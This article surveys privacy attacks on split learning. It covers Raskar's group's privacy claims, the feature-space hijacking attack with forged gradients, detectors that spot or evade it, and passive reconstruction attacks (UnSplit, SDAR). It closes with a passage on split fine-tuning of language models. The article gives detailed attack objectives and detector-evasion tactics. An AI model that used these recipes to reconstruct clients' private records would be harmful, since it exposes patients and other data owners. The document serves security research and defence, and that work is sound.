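# Attacks on split learning and Ramesh Raskar's privacy claims for it

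## How split learning works and what Raskar's group claimed for its privacy, 2018 to 2020

Split learning lets the owners of sensitive records train a neural network with an outside computing provider without handing over the records. A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another, and training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the final output matches known answers. In split learning, the data owner (the client) runs the first few layers on its own machines and sends the resulting numbers to a server, which runs most or all of the rest. Hospitals are the standard example. A small clinic seldom has enough scans to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy law or the limits of patients' consent often keep it from pooling scans with others.

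Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar devised split learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published it in 2018. Raskar is an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab, where he directs the Camera Culture research group and leads work on networked AI agents. His biography on the lab's *Ramesh Raskar* page lists split learning, labeled "private ML", among his co-inventions, along with a camera that sees around corners and low-cost eye-care devices.

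### The protocol

In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) call the client with the data Alice and the server Bob, names borrowed from cryptography. Both start from random weights.

1. The client passes a batch of records through its own layers. The last of these is the cut layer.
2. The client sends the outputs of the cut layer to the server, together with the labels, meaning the known answers (a diagnosis for each scan, say). Raskar's group later called these outputs "smashed data".
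3. The server passes the smashed data through the remaining layers and compares the resulting predictions with the labels.
4. The server works backwards from the error. It computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs, and updates its own layers.
5. The server sends the client the gradient for the cut layer's outputs. The client carries the calculation back through its own layers and updates them.

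Splitting the network does not change the mathematics. If F_a is the client's layers and F_b is the server's, the whole network is F_b(F_a(data)), and the chain rule lets the gradient pass through each half in turn. Accordingly, in Gupta and Raskar's experiments, a split network reached 92.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 92.45% for the same network on a single machine.

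When there are several clients, they take turns training a single network. Before its turn, each client fetches the first layers' weights from the client that trained last. In the peer-to-peer version, the server passes on the previous client's address and the two clients connect directly. In the centralized version, the previous client uploads an encrypted file of weights to the server or a third party, and the next client downloads and decrypts it. A client with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data reached 72.53% accuracy alone, and ten such clients together reached 92.45%.

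The basic protocol gives the server the labels, which in medicine may be the most sensitive data. Gupta and Raskar therefore describe a variant in which the client keeps the labels and also holds the final layers. The server returns its outputs to the client, which computes the predictions, compares them with the labels and starts the gradient calculation. The client still sends smashed data to the server. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, call this the U-shaped configuration and recommend it where labels include patients' disease status. They also describe a version for institutions that hold different data on the same patients, such as a radiology center and a pathology laboratory. Each institution trains its own first layers, and the server combines their outputs.

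Split learning's low computation for clients was as much of a selling point as its privacy. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues reported 0.1548 teraflops of computation per client, against 29.4 for federated learning, the better-known alternative in which every client trains a full copy of the model and shares its updates. That saving depends on the client running only the first few layers, which alter the data least.

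### Two claims about privacy

The group's papers and MIT's publicity contain two claims. The first is that raw data never leaves the client, which is true by design, whatever the server does. The second is that nobody can recover the raw data from what does leave the client. Outside researchers have disputed the second claim since 2020.

Much of the group's wording makes only the first claim. *No Peek* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018), a survey of distributed training methods, defines a "no peek" technique as one in which the server trains without "directly observing" raw data. A server that rebuilt every scan from smashed data would still satisfy that definition. But the survey also makes the second claim, attributing the protection to "the difficulty of recovering the underlying data from these representations" when the attacker does not know the client's weights.

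They support this claim by pointing to ReLU, a common operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A zero could have come from any negative number, so the step has no inverse. This is true for one neuron, but a layer contains many neurons that receive the same inputs, and two outputs can determine a value that one can't. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together determine x exactly. An attacker who knows roughly what chest X-rays look like also doesn't need an exact inverse, since a close likeness of the patient's scan is already a breach.

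The survey is more guarded elsewhere. Its comparison of methods lists split learning under "Partial/Full Leakage", at the end of the scale where the least leakage is expected. It also acknowledges that split learning lacks the theoretical backing of differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much a change in the protected data can alter what a system releases. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the workshop version of the health paper, leaves combining split learning with differential privacy to future work.

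MIT's publicity is less careful. On *Secure Training of Deep Neural Network Over Several Agents*, its web page offering the invention to companies, MIT's Technology Licensing Office describes the system as "protecting the particulars of the data from unauthorized viewing" and calls existing multi-party methods "insecure". The page lists two granted US patents, both with "secure training" in the title.

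In August 2026, the text of MIT Media Lab's *Split Learning* project page made only the first claim, that clients train models "without sharing any raw data or detailed information about the model". The press coverage listed below it included a headline from *MIT Technology Review*, "A new AI method can train on medical records without revealing patient ...". Another headline said the method "can train on your health data without threatening your privacy". Journalists wrote these headlines, and the group is not responsible for every word, but they assert the second claim outright and the lab displayed them without qualification. The page's list of papers stopped at 2019.

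### The security argument of 2018

The founding paper's only argument for the second claim takes up less than a page. Gupta and Raskar say at the start that "a rigorous information theoretical analysis of security is beyond the scope" of their work, and they sketch why reconstruction should be "extremely challenging".

In their view, the server would need the client's current weights to build a decoder, a program that turns smashed data back into records. Suppose the client's part of the network includes a fully connected layer of N neurons, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. Those neurons can be reordered, along with their connections, in N! ways (N × (N−1) × … × 1) without changing the function the network computes. They conclude that the server would have to try at least N! possibilities to find the client's weights. With 4,096 neurons and one try per second,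 this would take longer than the age of the universe.

The arithmetic is correct, and even understated, because twenty neurons would be enough at one try per second. The problem is what the number measures.

Suppose a layer of three neurons receives two positive numbers, a and b, and outputs a, b and a+b. The next layer multiplies these by 2, 3 and −1 and adds the results. For the record (1, 2), the three neurons output (1, 2, 3), and the next layer gives 2 + 6 − 3 = 5. If the neurons are reordered as a+b, a, b, they output (3, 1, 2). With the multipliers reordered to match, as −1, 2 and 3, the result is still −3 + 2 + 6 = 5. All 3! = 6 orderings give the same result for every record when the multipliers are reordered this way. Any of the six is therefore a correct answer to what the layer computes, and having more correct answers does not make it harder to find one.

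The attacker doesn't need to search through the orderings anyway. Suppose the client uses the second ordering, and the attacker knows that the record (1, 2) produced the smashed data (3, 1, 2) and that (5, 1) produced (6, 5, 1). The second and third numbers of the smashed data are the record, and any linear rule that fits these two pairs will recover every later record. If the client had used one of the other five orderings, the same fitting procedure would have picked out different positions, so the attacker never has to list the orderings or learn any weights. Real layers mix their inputs far more thoroughly, so a practical decoder is a neural network that learns from thousands of such pairs, but it also adapts to whichever ordering the client uses.

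A decoder therefore does not require the client's weights, but it does require matched pairs or some substitute for them. One way to get pairs is through the turn-taking protocol, in which every client receives the current weights of the first layers from its predecessor. A server that colludes with a single client can obtain those weights, run any images it likes through the client's layers, and produce as many pairs as it wants. Encrypting the weights in transit does not prevent this, since the next client must decrypt them to train. Gupta and Raskar accept that a decoder is possible when the attacker has these weights. Passing them between clients is also hard to reconcile with the statement in *Split learning for health* that the method does not share "model details with collaborating institutions". The exposure depends on the version in use, since the pseudocode in the *No Peek* survey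 gives each client its own weights and has no hand-over step.

The argument also covers fewer networks than it seems to, because it needs a fully connected layer on the client's side. In the image networks that Gupta and Raskar tested, such as VGG and AlexNet, the fully connected layers come last, while the savings they advertise come from having the client run only the first few layers.

### Measuring the leak

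Within a year the group was treating leakage as a problem to reduce. Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing leakage in distributed deep learning for sensitive health data*, measured it with distance correlation, a statistic that picks up linear and non-linear dependence alike. Take n records x₁ … xₙ with their smashed data z₁ … zₙ. Compute the distance between every two records, and separately the distance between every two sets of smashed data. In each of these two tables, subtract from every entry its row mean and its column mean and add the mean of the whole table. Call the results A and B. Then

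dCov(X, Z) = √( (1/n²) Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ )

DCOR(X, Z) = dCov(X, Z) / √( dCov(X, X) · dCov(Z, Z) )

The value is high when records that lie far apart as raw data also lie far apart as smashed data. It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when the smashed data is a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of the raw data. The smashed data was supposed to be hard to trace back, but for ordinary split learning the group found high values of 0.92 on microscope images of colorectal tissue and 0.95 on handwritten digits.

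Researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea ran an early outside test. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five types, using 26,490 samples from a public database. The client held two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, and each layer produced 16 output channels. Accuracy was 98.9%, the same as without the split. They assumed the attacker was an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives.

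This server hardly needed an attack, because some single channels of the smashed data looked like the original heartbeats when Abuadbba and colleagues plotted them. The most revealing channel had an average distance correlation of 0.89 with the raw signal, or 0.86 when the client held three layers. Some channels were also very close to the original when measured by dynamic time warping, which compares two signals after stretching them locally to line up.

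They then tried two remedies. The first gave the client more layers, up to eight, which made many channels unrecognizable but lowered the most revealing one only to 0.69. Because the server receives all sixteen channels, the data is only as well protected as it is in the worst one. The extra layers also reduced accuracy and gave the client more of the computing work that split learning was meant to spare it. The second remedy added random noise to the smashed data under differential privacy, in which a smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1 the noise hid every channel, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50%.

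Abuadbba and colleagues present their result as evidence against Gupta and Raskar's view that reconstruction would be infeasible. The evidence is strong for the case they tested, but they tested only one dataset, one kind of signal and a very shallow client. They did not train a decoder, and they note that networks for one-dimensional signals usually have far fewer layers than networks for images.

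### NoPeek

The group's own remedy was to make the network unlearn the resemblance during training. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, developed the method that the 2019 paper had introduced. It replaces the usual training objective with a weighted sum:

α1·DCOR(X, Z) + α2·CCE(Y_true, Y)

Here X is the raw data, Z the smashed data, and CCE the categorical cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong classifications. Training reduces both terms, so the first layers learn to remove information about X from Z, except what the task needs. A larger α1 gives more privacy but somewhat reduces accuracy or lengthens training. Early rounds of training would leak data before the first term had taken effect, so the client can begin with a "burn-in" period in which it decorrelates its data on its own and sends nothing.

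*NoPeek* assumes a stronger attacker than the 2018 argument did. This attacker has some leaked raw records and the smashed data for them, and trains a decoder on the pairs. Vepakomma and colleagues built such a decoder as a test. For CIFAR-10, they took 10,000 images that the main network had not trained on, trained the decoder on 90% of them and their smashed data, and evaluated it on the rest. The decoder never received the client's weights, yet it produced recognizable faces from the smashed data of an ordinarily trained network. The group's own experiment therefore contradicts the 2018 premise that a decoder depends on the client revealing its weights.

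With NoPeek the decoder did much worse. Distance correlation fell from about 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller relative loss of accuracy. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the network predicted age, race and gender, most reconstructions became unidentifiable and closer to an average face, while classification accuracy stayed at about 0.82. Adding uniform noise to the smashed data also blocked reconstruction, but left the classifier no better than chance. The 2019 version had reported similar drops in distance correlation, from 0.92 to 0.33 on the tissue images and from 0.95 to 0.19 on the digits. *Reducing Leakage in Distributed Deep Learning for Sensitive Health Data*, the MIT Technology Licensing Office's page for the resulting patent, uses more cautious wording than was used for split learning itself: the network "may prevent an attacker from reconstructing raw data".

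These results show that one decoder failed, and Vepakomma and colleagues rightly caution that a better one may exist. Low distance correlation does not limit how much an attacker can recover, because a thorough but reversible scrambling of the data would also score low. The 2019 paper sketches a theoretical link between distance covariance and invertibility, but the derivation equates the determinant of a covariance matrix with cross-entropy. The two are not equal in general, so the case for NoPeek rests on the experiments.

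Vepakomma and colleagues also assume in those experiments that the server trains the model it agreed to train, and they list "malicious training" among the attacks they do not consider. In the protocol, the client updates its layers with whatever gradient the server returns and has no built-in way to check that the gradient is for the agreed task. Later in 2020, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi built their feature-space hijacking attack on a server that sends forged gradients, which falls outside NoPeek's threat model.

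## The hijacking attack of Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi and the replies to it, 2020 to 2023

A server that sends false gradients can control what the client's layers learn. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) used this to make the client produce smashed data that the server can decode. They call the method the feature-space hijacking attack. A feature space is the range of outputs that a layer can produce. They released the paper as a preprint in December 2020 and presented it in 2021 at ACM CCS, a leading computer security conference.

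The attacker is a malicious server that does not know the structure or weights of the client's layers, or the task that the clients want to train. It has auxiliary data from the same domain. If the clients hold photographs of faces, for instance, the server has other photographs of faces, and the two sets need not overlap. NoPeek's attacker had leaked private records, which this attack does not need.

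The 2018 argument about how hard the client's weights are to find does not apply to the hijacking attack, because the server changes those weights to serve the attack.

### How the attack works

The server discards its part of the agreed network and trains three networks of its own. The pilot encoder, E, turns a record into a set of numbers the same size as the smashed data. The decoder, E⁻¹, turns such a set back into a record. The discriminator, D, takes such a set and outputs the probability that it came from the pilot encoder rather than the client. As before, F_a stands for the client's layers. X_priv is the private data and X_aux is the server's auxiliary data.

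1. The server trains E and E⁻¹ together on its own data as an autoencoder, a pair of networks that should reproduce their input. It minimizes

   L_E = d( E⁻¹(E(X_aux)), X_aux )

   where d is the average squared difference between pixels. The loss is small when the decoder restores the server's own pictures accurately.

2. The client sends its smashed data as usual, and the server uses it to train the discriminator by minimizing

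   L_D = log(1 − D(E(X_aux))) + log(D(F_a(X_priv)))

   The first term pushes D's output toward 1 for the pilot encoder's numbers, and the second pushes it toward 0 for the client's.

3. The server sets a new objective for the client's layers:

   L_F = log(1 − D(F_a(X_priv)))

This loss is low when D misclassifies smashed data as the pilot encoder's output. It is about −0.1 when D assigns that label a probability of 0.1, and about −2.3 when the probability is 0.9. The server needs only D and the smashed data to compute the loss's gradient with respect to the smashed data. It sends this forged gradient to the client, which backpropagates it through layers the server has no access to and updates them.

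4. After enough rounds, the client's outputs occupy the same feature space as the pilot encoder's. The server then runs the smashed data through its decoder, and E⁻¹(F_a(X_priv)) is a close copy of the private records.

Steps 2 and 3 form a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that developers more often use to produce realistic images. In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the logarithms with the Wasserstein loss, a related objective that makes this kind of training more stable.

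Ideally the server would train F_a to give the same output as E for every record, but it cannot see the records. The discriminator only makes the two sets of outputs match in distribution, so a private picture could in principle be mapped to where the pilot encoder puts a different kind of picture. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, tested the attack on small pictures of clothing and found that when the auxiliary data contained no bags, some of the client's bags were reconstructed as shoes. The decoder usually returns the right picture in experiments, but the loss functions do not guarantee it.

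U-shaped split learning does not protect against this attack. The server can send arbitrary numbers to the client's final layers and ignore the gradient that comes back. If the client monitors its loss to detect an attack, the server can separately train a dummy network on the agreed task and send the client that network's outputs. The client's loss then falls as expected, while its first layers receive gradients only from the discriminator D.

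### What the attack recovered

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Omniglot (handwritten examples of 1,623 characters) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The client held the training part of each dataset and the server held the validation part. Reconstructions of the digits and clothing were good within about 1,000 training rounds. Omniglot took about 2,000 and CelebA about 3,000. The server can usually prolong training for as many rounds as it needs, because the clients rely on its reports of the model's performance to decide when to stop.

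Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi repeated the attack at four cut depths. A deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final reconstruction error. Abuadbba and colleagues had found that extra client layers gave some protection against a server that only observes, but they give little against this attack because the forged gradient trains them too.

Drawing the client's and server's data from the same collection favors the attacker, so Pasquini and colleagues also tried poorer auxiliary data. When the client held CelebA images and the server used UTKFace, which has a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, the average error barely rose. When they swapped the two collections, the server reconstructed infants and gray-scale photographs, although CelebA has neither. They also ran ten attacks on MNIST, each time removing one digit from the auxiliary data. The server reconstructed the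 missing digit with only slightly more error than the others, except for zero, which had a clearly larger error but was still recognizable.

In a harder test, the server used STL-10, which has ten kinds of animals and vehicles, to attack TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of objects. About 95% of the private categories were new to the server, and the reconstructions had altered colors and missing details. In the test closest to split learning's medical purpose, the server used 900 images of skin lesions to attack a separate collection of 10,015, and again succeeded. Pasquini and colleagues write that such pictures could re-identify patients, but they did not test this, and a close-up of a mole would seldom identify anyone without other records for comparison.

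Later measurements suggest that the quality of the reconstructions depends heavily on the kind of image. In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023) let the attack run undisturbed and compared its reconstructions with the originals by structural similarity, an index on which identical images score 1. The average was 0.85 for MNIST, 0.68 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.23 for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 categories. These scores support the word "precise" for the MNIST digits, but it is too strong for the varied photographs of CIFAR-100.

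To infer only one attribute of each record, the server replaces the decoder with a simple classifier and trains it, along with the pilot encoder, on auxiliary data labeled for that attribute. The forged gradients then push the client to produce smashed data from which a classifier can easily infer the attribute. On CelebA and UTKFace, Pasquini and colleagues inferred gender with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than full reconstruction took. On a set of photographs of 40 people, the server soon identified the person in every picture, but it needed labeled photographs of the same 40 people to do so. The server also knows which client sent each batch, so it can trace every record to its source.

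Clients can also attack each other, even when the server is honest. Pasquini and colleagues adapted an attack on federated learning in which a malicious client trains an image generator and uses the shared model to judge its output. In split learning, this training would also alter the server's layers and make them unsuitable for judging the images. The client therefore multiplies the gradient it sends to the server by a tiny constant, 0.00001 in the experiments, so that the server's layers hardly change, and divides the returned gradient by the same constant. With ten honest clients and 10,000 rounds, the generator produced typical examples of a chosen class. Where a class consists of one person's photographs, a typical example shows that person's face, although it is not a copy of any individual photograph.

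### NoPeek against a malicious server

NoPeek's privacy term is the distance correlation weighted by α1. The client can compute this term and its gradient without the server, so it updates its layers with the sum of that gradient and the one the server supplies.

Pasquini and colleagues raised α1, the weight on the defense's privacy term, from 100 to 10,000 in attacks on MNIST. At 100 the defense made no difference. Only very large values stopped the attack, and at those values the privacy term so dominated training that the network failed to learn the agreed task or learned it extremely slowly. The server then multiplied its own loss by 25, and the attack succeeded even at the largest values. The defense depends on the ratio between the two terms, so a privacy weight of 10,000 against a loss multiplied by 25 is equivalent to a weight of 400 against the original loss. The client could cap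 the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also weaken the training signal from an honest server.

Their appendix describes a second way around NoPeek. They trained an encoder and decoder on CelebA to minimize both distance correlation and reconstruction error. Distance correlation fell as low as when they minimized it alone, yet the decoder could still rebuild the faces. A malicious server could therefore steer the client into a feature space where NoPeek's own measure would indicate good privacy even though the server could reconstruct the client's data.

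Vepakomma and colleagues, in Raskar's group, had left malicious training out of NoPeek's scope, and Pasquini and colleagues grant that NoPeek seems to offer reasonable security against a passive attacker. Their hijacking test therefore does not contradict NoPeek's published results. But it does show how much the exclusion left out, because the NoPeek paper describes the server as "untrusted" yet relies on it to train the agreed model. A hospital that chose split learning because it did not trust the server would need protection against a server that departs from that training.

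### "Security through obscurity"

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that splitting a network achieves little beyond "security through obscurity", meaning that a system is safe only while outsiders don't know how it works. The client's random weights don't protect its data as a secret key would, because the server can decode the data without learning them. The researchers see no way to stop the server from controlling what the client learns "without rethinking the entire protocol from scratch".

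They also compare split learning unfavorably with federated learning. They write that the two have similar weaknesses, but that split learning "consistently leaks more information" and makes attacks harder to detect. They did not run the two methods side by side to measure the leakage. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) treat the exposure of gradients or intermediate outputs as a problem of collaborative learning in general. They note that attackers can also reconstruct raw inputs from the gradients that federated clients share.

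The point about detection is stronger. A federated client holds the whole model and can measure its accuracy on the agreed task, but a split learning client holds only part of the model and depends on the server for the rest of the calculation. The server can then return results from the dummy network.

### How clients can detect hijacking

Pasquini and colleagues expected detection to be difficult for that reason. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) bases detection on the fact that the forged loss, L_F, contains no labels. A hijacking server's gradients are therefore the same whether a scan is labelled "healthy" or "diseased", whereas an honest server's gradients depend on the label.

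With SplitGuard, the client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. If the server is honest, the gradient for this fake batch pulls the model away from what it has learned, so it should point in a different direction from the usual gradients and be larger. Let F be the gradients from fake batches and R those from regular ones, and divide R at random into R₁ and R₂. Let θ be the angle between the sums of two sets of gradients, and d the difference between their average sizes. The client computes

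S = [ θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂) ] / [ d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + c ]

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second product in the numerator shows how much ordinary gradients differ from each other by chance. If fake gradients differ no more than that, S is close to zero and the client has reason to suspect a hijack. The client converts S to a score between 0 and 1, and in the experiments a score below 0.9 counted as suspicious. It also discards the updates from fake batches. An honest server can't do the same, since it doesn't know which batches are fake, but the accuracy of the finished models showed no consistent decline.

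Erdoğan and colleagues ran 100 hijacked and 100 honest trainings on each of four datasets. SplitGuard detected every hijack within the first epoch, or pass through the training data, even when the server tried to hide the attack by averaging the forged loss with the honest one. A fast rule, which reacts to a single low score, stopped the attack while its reconstructions were little more than noise, but on CIFAR-100 it also wrongly flagged 90% of honest servers. A slower rule, which takes a majority vote over groups of scores, reduced this to 11% but let the attack run for more than half an epoch.

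Later attacks reportedly evaded such checks. One was built specifically to get past SplitGuard, and others, according to Khan and Michalas (2025) in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, disturb training far less than the original hijack did. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, therefore proposed a detector that sends no fake batches the server could notice. Their Gradients Scrutinizer compares the gradients the client already receives. In honest training, two pictures with the same label tend to produce more similar gradients than two with different labels. Under hijacking, this gap should largely disappear. The client combines the size of the gap with the overlap between the two groups and with how smoothly their averages change from step to step, since adversarial training is less stable.

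The detector begins at step 50 and decides over a window of ten steps. It flagged the hijack at step 59, the earliest it could, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, before the server had recovered anything meaningful. Fu and colleagues also designed four attacks in which the server knows about the detector and tries to make its gradients depend on labels, and the detector caught all four. It was less reliable with batches of 16 pictures instead of 64, and with an uneven mix of digits in MNIST. Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the expected gap is exactly zero under hijacking, arguing that the forged loss contains no labels. The proof is flawed because the gradient still depends on the picture, and pictures with different labels look different. The support for the detector therefore comes from the experiments, which are good.

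SplitOut, a third approach, has the client train a copy of the entire network for a short time on about 1% of its own data before joining, and keep the gradients as a sample of honest ones. The client then checks the server's gradients against this sample using local outlier factor, a standard method that flags points in sparser surroundings than their neighbors. In 100 runs per dataset, SplitOut detected every ordinary hijack and every run of the attack designed to evade SplitGuard. The table gives the share of honest servers that each method wrongly flagged, followed by the average point in the first epoch at which the method detected the hijack.

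| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast rule | 1%, at 2% | 9%, at 2% | 20%, at 11% | 90%, at 12% |
| SplitGuard, voting rule | 0%, at 55% | 0%, at 55% | 2%, at 70% | 11%, at 65% |
| SplitOut, 1% of data | 0%, at 1% | 0%, at 1% | 2%, at 1% | 14%, at 1% |

SplitOut is fast, but it requires the client to run the entire network briefly, which split learning was supposed to make unnecessary. The client must also know roughly what the server's layers look like. When its copy had a different structure from the real network, it needed far more than 1% of the data to keep false alarms low on the photographs. A larger gap, which the *SplitOut* paper acknowledges, is that all three detectors were tested only against attacks that begin with the first batch. A server could train honestly for several epochs and then attack.

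### Why differential privacy did not stop it

Gawron and Stubbings, of the data company LiveRamp, tried to prevent the attack rather than detect it. They gave the client a differentially private optimizer, which limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise before the client updates its layers. The server cannot switch off the noise because the client controls it.

On MNIST with ε = 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 rounds, though that had been plenty without the noise. After 100,000 rounds they were nearly perfect. With the much stricter ε = 0.5, the reconstructions were still poor after 100,000 rounds, but the error was falling steadily. Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay" the attack. Fu and colleagues also found differential privacy ineffective.

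A differentially private optimizer adds noise to limit what the finished weights reveal about any one training record, so that someone who later obtains the model cannot extract the records from it. That limit does not cover the smashed data, which the client computes directly from each record and sends without noise. The client also cannot add enough noise to its updates to make the server's objective unlearnable, because the agreed task would become unlearnable too. It could add noise to the smashed data instead, but Abuadbba and colleagues had found that enough noise to hide the heartbeats ruined accuracy.

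A delay is still of some use because it gives a detector more time, and Erdoğan and colleagues suggest combining the noise with SplitGuard for this reason. Gawron and Stubbings also tried compressing the pictures before training. This made the celebrities in CelebA unidentifiable, but it left some distinctive features visible and may reduce accuracy on other tasks. They mainly recommend a secure computing environment in which every party, including the server, can run only certified training code. That would rule out forged gradients, but the client's protection would then come from the certification rather than the split.

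## Recovering inputs and labels without breaking the protocol, 2021 to 2026

The detectors described so far check for forged gradients, so they cannot catch a passive attacker, which trains the agreed model and works separately on copies of the messages it receives. The client sees an ordinary training run and gets a working model.

Such an attacker lacks the leaked records and matching smashed data that NoPeek's attacker had. It cannot steer the client's layers the way a hijacking server can, or run its own images through them. To build a decoder, it must first work out what those layers do.

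### Fitting the input and the weights together

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) gave the server no auxiliary data. The server has only the structure of the client's layers, which is realistic when its owner designs the network. It creates a copy of those layers, F̃_a, with random weights, and a trial picture, x̃. For smashed data z, it then alternates between two steps.

1. It keeps the copy fixed and adjusts the picture to reduce d(F̃_a(x̃), z) + λ·TV(x̃).
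2. It keeps the picture fixed and adjusts the copy's weights to reduce d(F̃_a(x̃), z).

Here d is again the mean squared difference. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so this term favors smooth pictures over noisy ones. Adjusting the picture and the weights at the same time often worked badly. Recovering one picture took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

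Erdoğan and colleagues tested the attack on 50 pictures from each of three datasets. On MNIST digits, the reconstruction error was 0.048 against a trained client with one layer and 0.098 with six layers, though it did not rise steadily in between. The attack also gives the server a usable copy of the client's layers. With one layer, the copied model classified 97.45% of new digits correctly, against 98% for the original, but with six layers it classified only 63.3% correctly.

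A good match to the smashed data does not guarantee the right picture. If the client multiplies a record of 3 by a weight of 2 and sends 6, a record of 2 and a weight of 3 fit just as well. The network's structure and the preference for smooth pictures narrow the possibilities, but apparently not enough in deeper networks. Zhu, Luo and colleagues, in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, ran UnSplit against clients with nine or more layers and got unrecognizable pictures. At the deepest cut they tried, each batch took almost two hours on half of a data-center graphics processor.

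### Simulating the client

Zhu and colleagues presented the SDAR attack at the security conference NDSS in 2025. It needs labeled auxiliary data from the same domain, but it reconstructs pictures far better than UnSplit.

SDAR exploits the server's own layers, which training has adapted to the client's smashed data. The server builds a simulated client and, holding its own layers fixed, trains the simulated client on auxiliary data until those layers classify its outputs correctly. The simulated client should then produce outputs similar to the real client's. The server can run any picture through the simulated client, so it can make as many pairs of pictures and outputs as it likes and use them to train a decoder that turns outputs back into pictures.

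PCAT, which Gao and Zhang developed at about the same time, works in essentially this way. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), FORA also matches the simulated client's outputs to the real ones, using a discriminator and a statistical measure of the distance between the two sets.

When Zhu and colleagues tried the basic method, the decoder restored the auxiliary pictures well and failed on the private ones. The simulated client had found a solution that suited its own data and differed from the real client's. SDAR corrects this with two discriminators. The first, D₁, estimates the probability that an output came from the real client, and the simulated client F̃_a minimizes

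ℓ( F_b(F̃_a(X_aux)), Y_aux ) − λ₁·log D₁(F̃_a(X_aux))

where ℓ is the classification loss and Y_aux the auxiliary labels. The first term keeps the simulated client compatible with the server's layers, and the second rewards outputs that D₁ mistakes for the client's. The second discriminator compares the decoder's reconstructions of private records with real auxiliary pictures, which pushes the decoder toward realistic results. Unlike in the hijacking attack, the discriminators' gradients never leave the server.

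The tests used two standard 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10. Zhu and colleagues divided each dataset between the client and the server, with no picture in both parts. The table shows the average squared error per pixel for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Filling every picture with the dataset's average color would give an error of about 0.06.

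| Layers at the client | SDAR | SDAR, client's structure unknown | PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 | 0.0237 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 | 0.0337 |
| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 | 0.0382 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 | 0.0568 |

At 15 layers, PCAT did hardly better than the plain color, while SDAR still produced recognizable pictures. Most of the difference came from SDAR's first discriminator. Removing it raised SDAR's error to 0.0579, while removing only the second raised it to 0.0234. SDAR's pictures at this depth were only slightly worse than those from the hijacking attack, and the agreed model trained normally. A malicious server therefore gains little from forging gradients if it has suitable auxiliary data.

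Giving the client more layers slows SDAR but doesn't stop it. Even when Zhu and colleagues gave the client every convolutional layer, leaving the server with only 650 weights, the attack's error was still falling after 40,000 rounds. Narrower layers also make the attack harder, because they send the server fewer numbers about each picture. Halving the number of filters in each layer raised the error, and doubling it lowered the error. Earlier attacks were often tested on wide, shallow clients, which are easier to attack, and this explains part of their success. PCAT's original tests, for example, used up to 512 filters on CIFAR-10's small pictures, compared with at most 64 in ResNet-20.

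SDAR tolerates a shortage of auxiliary data quite well. When the server had a twentieth as many pictures as the client, the attack's error at 15 layers rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 classes from the auxiliary data raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. But the auxiliary data must not contain classes that the private data lacks, so the server needs to know the task fairly well. The hijacking attack works without that knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also drew both parties' pictures from the same collection and included no medical images, so their figures probably overstate how well SDAR would work for an attacker who has to find similar scans elsewhere.

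### Language models

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on specialized text, and many organizations lack the hardware to do this on their own. Split fine-tuning usually uses a U-shaped design, which should protect the labels.

For language models, the labels are almost the same text as the input, because the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). If the training text is "The patient has diabetes", the input is "The patient has" and the labels are "patient has diabetes". A server that infers the labels has the whole text except its first word.

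Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a system in which the server also combines the clients' updated weights after each round, and so has its own copy of the final layers. The server can run its outputs through that copy to get the model's predictions, which are guesses at the text. Fine-tuning is meant to make those guesses more accurate, so noise that makes them less accurate for the server tends to harm the training too. Jin and colleagues assume that the server knows the client's weights after every local step, which is more than it would normally see.

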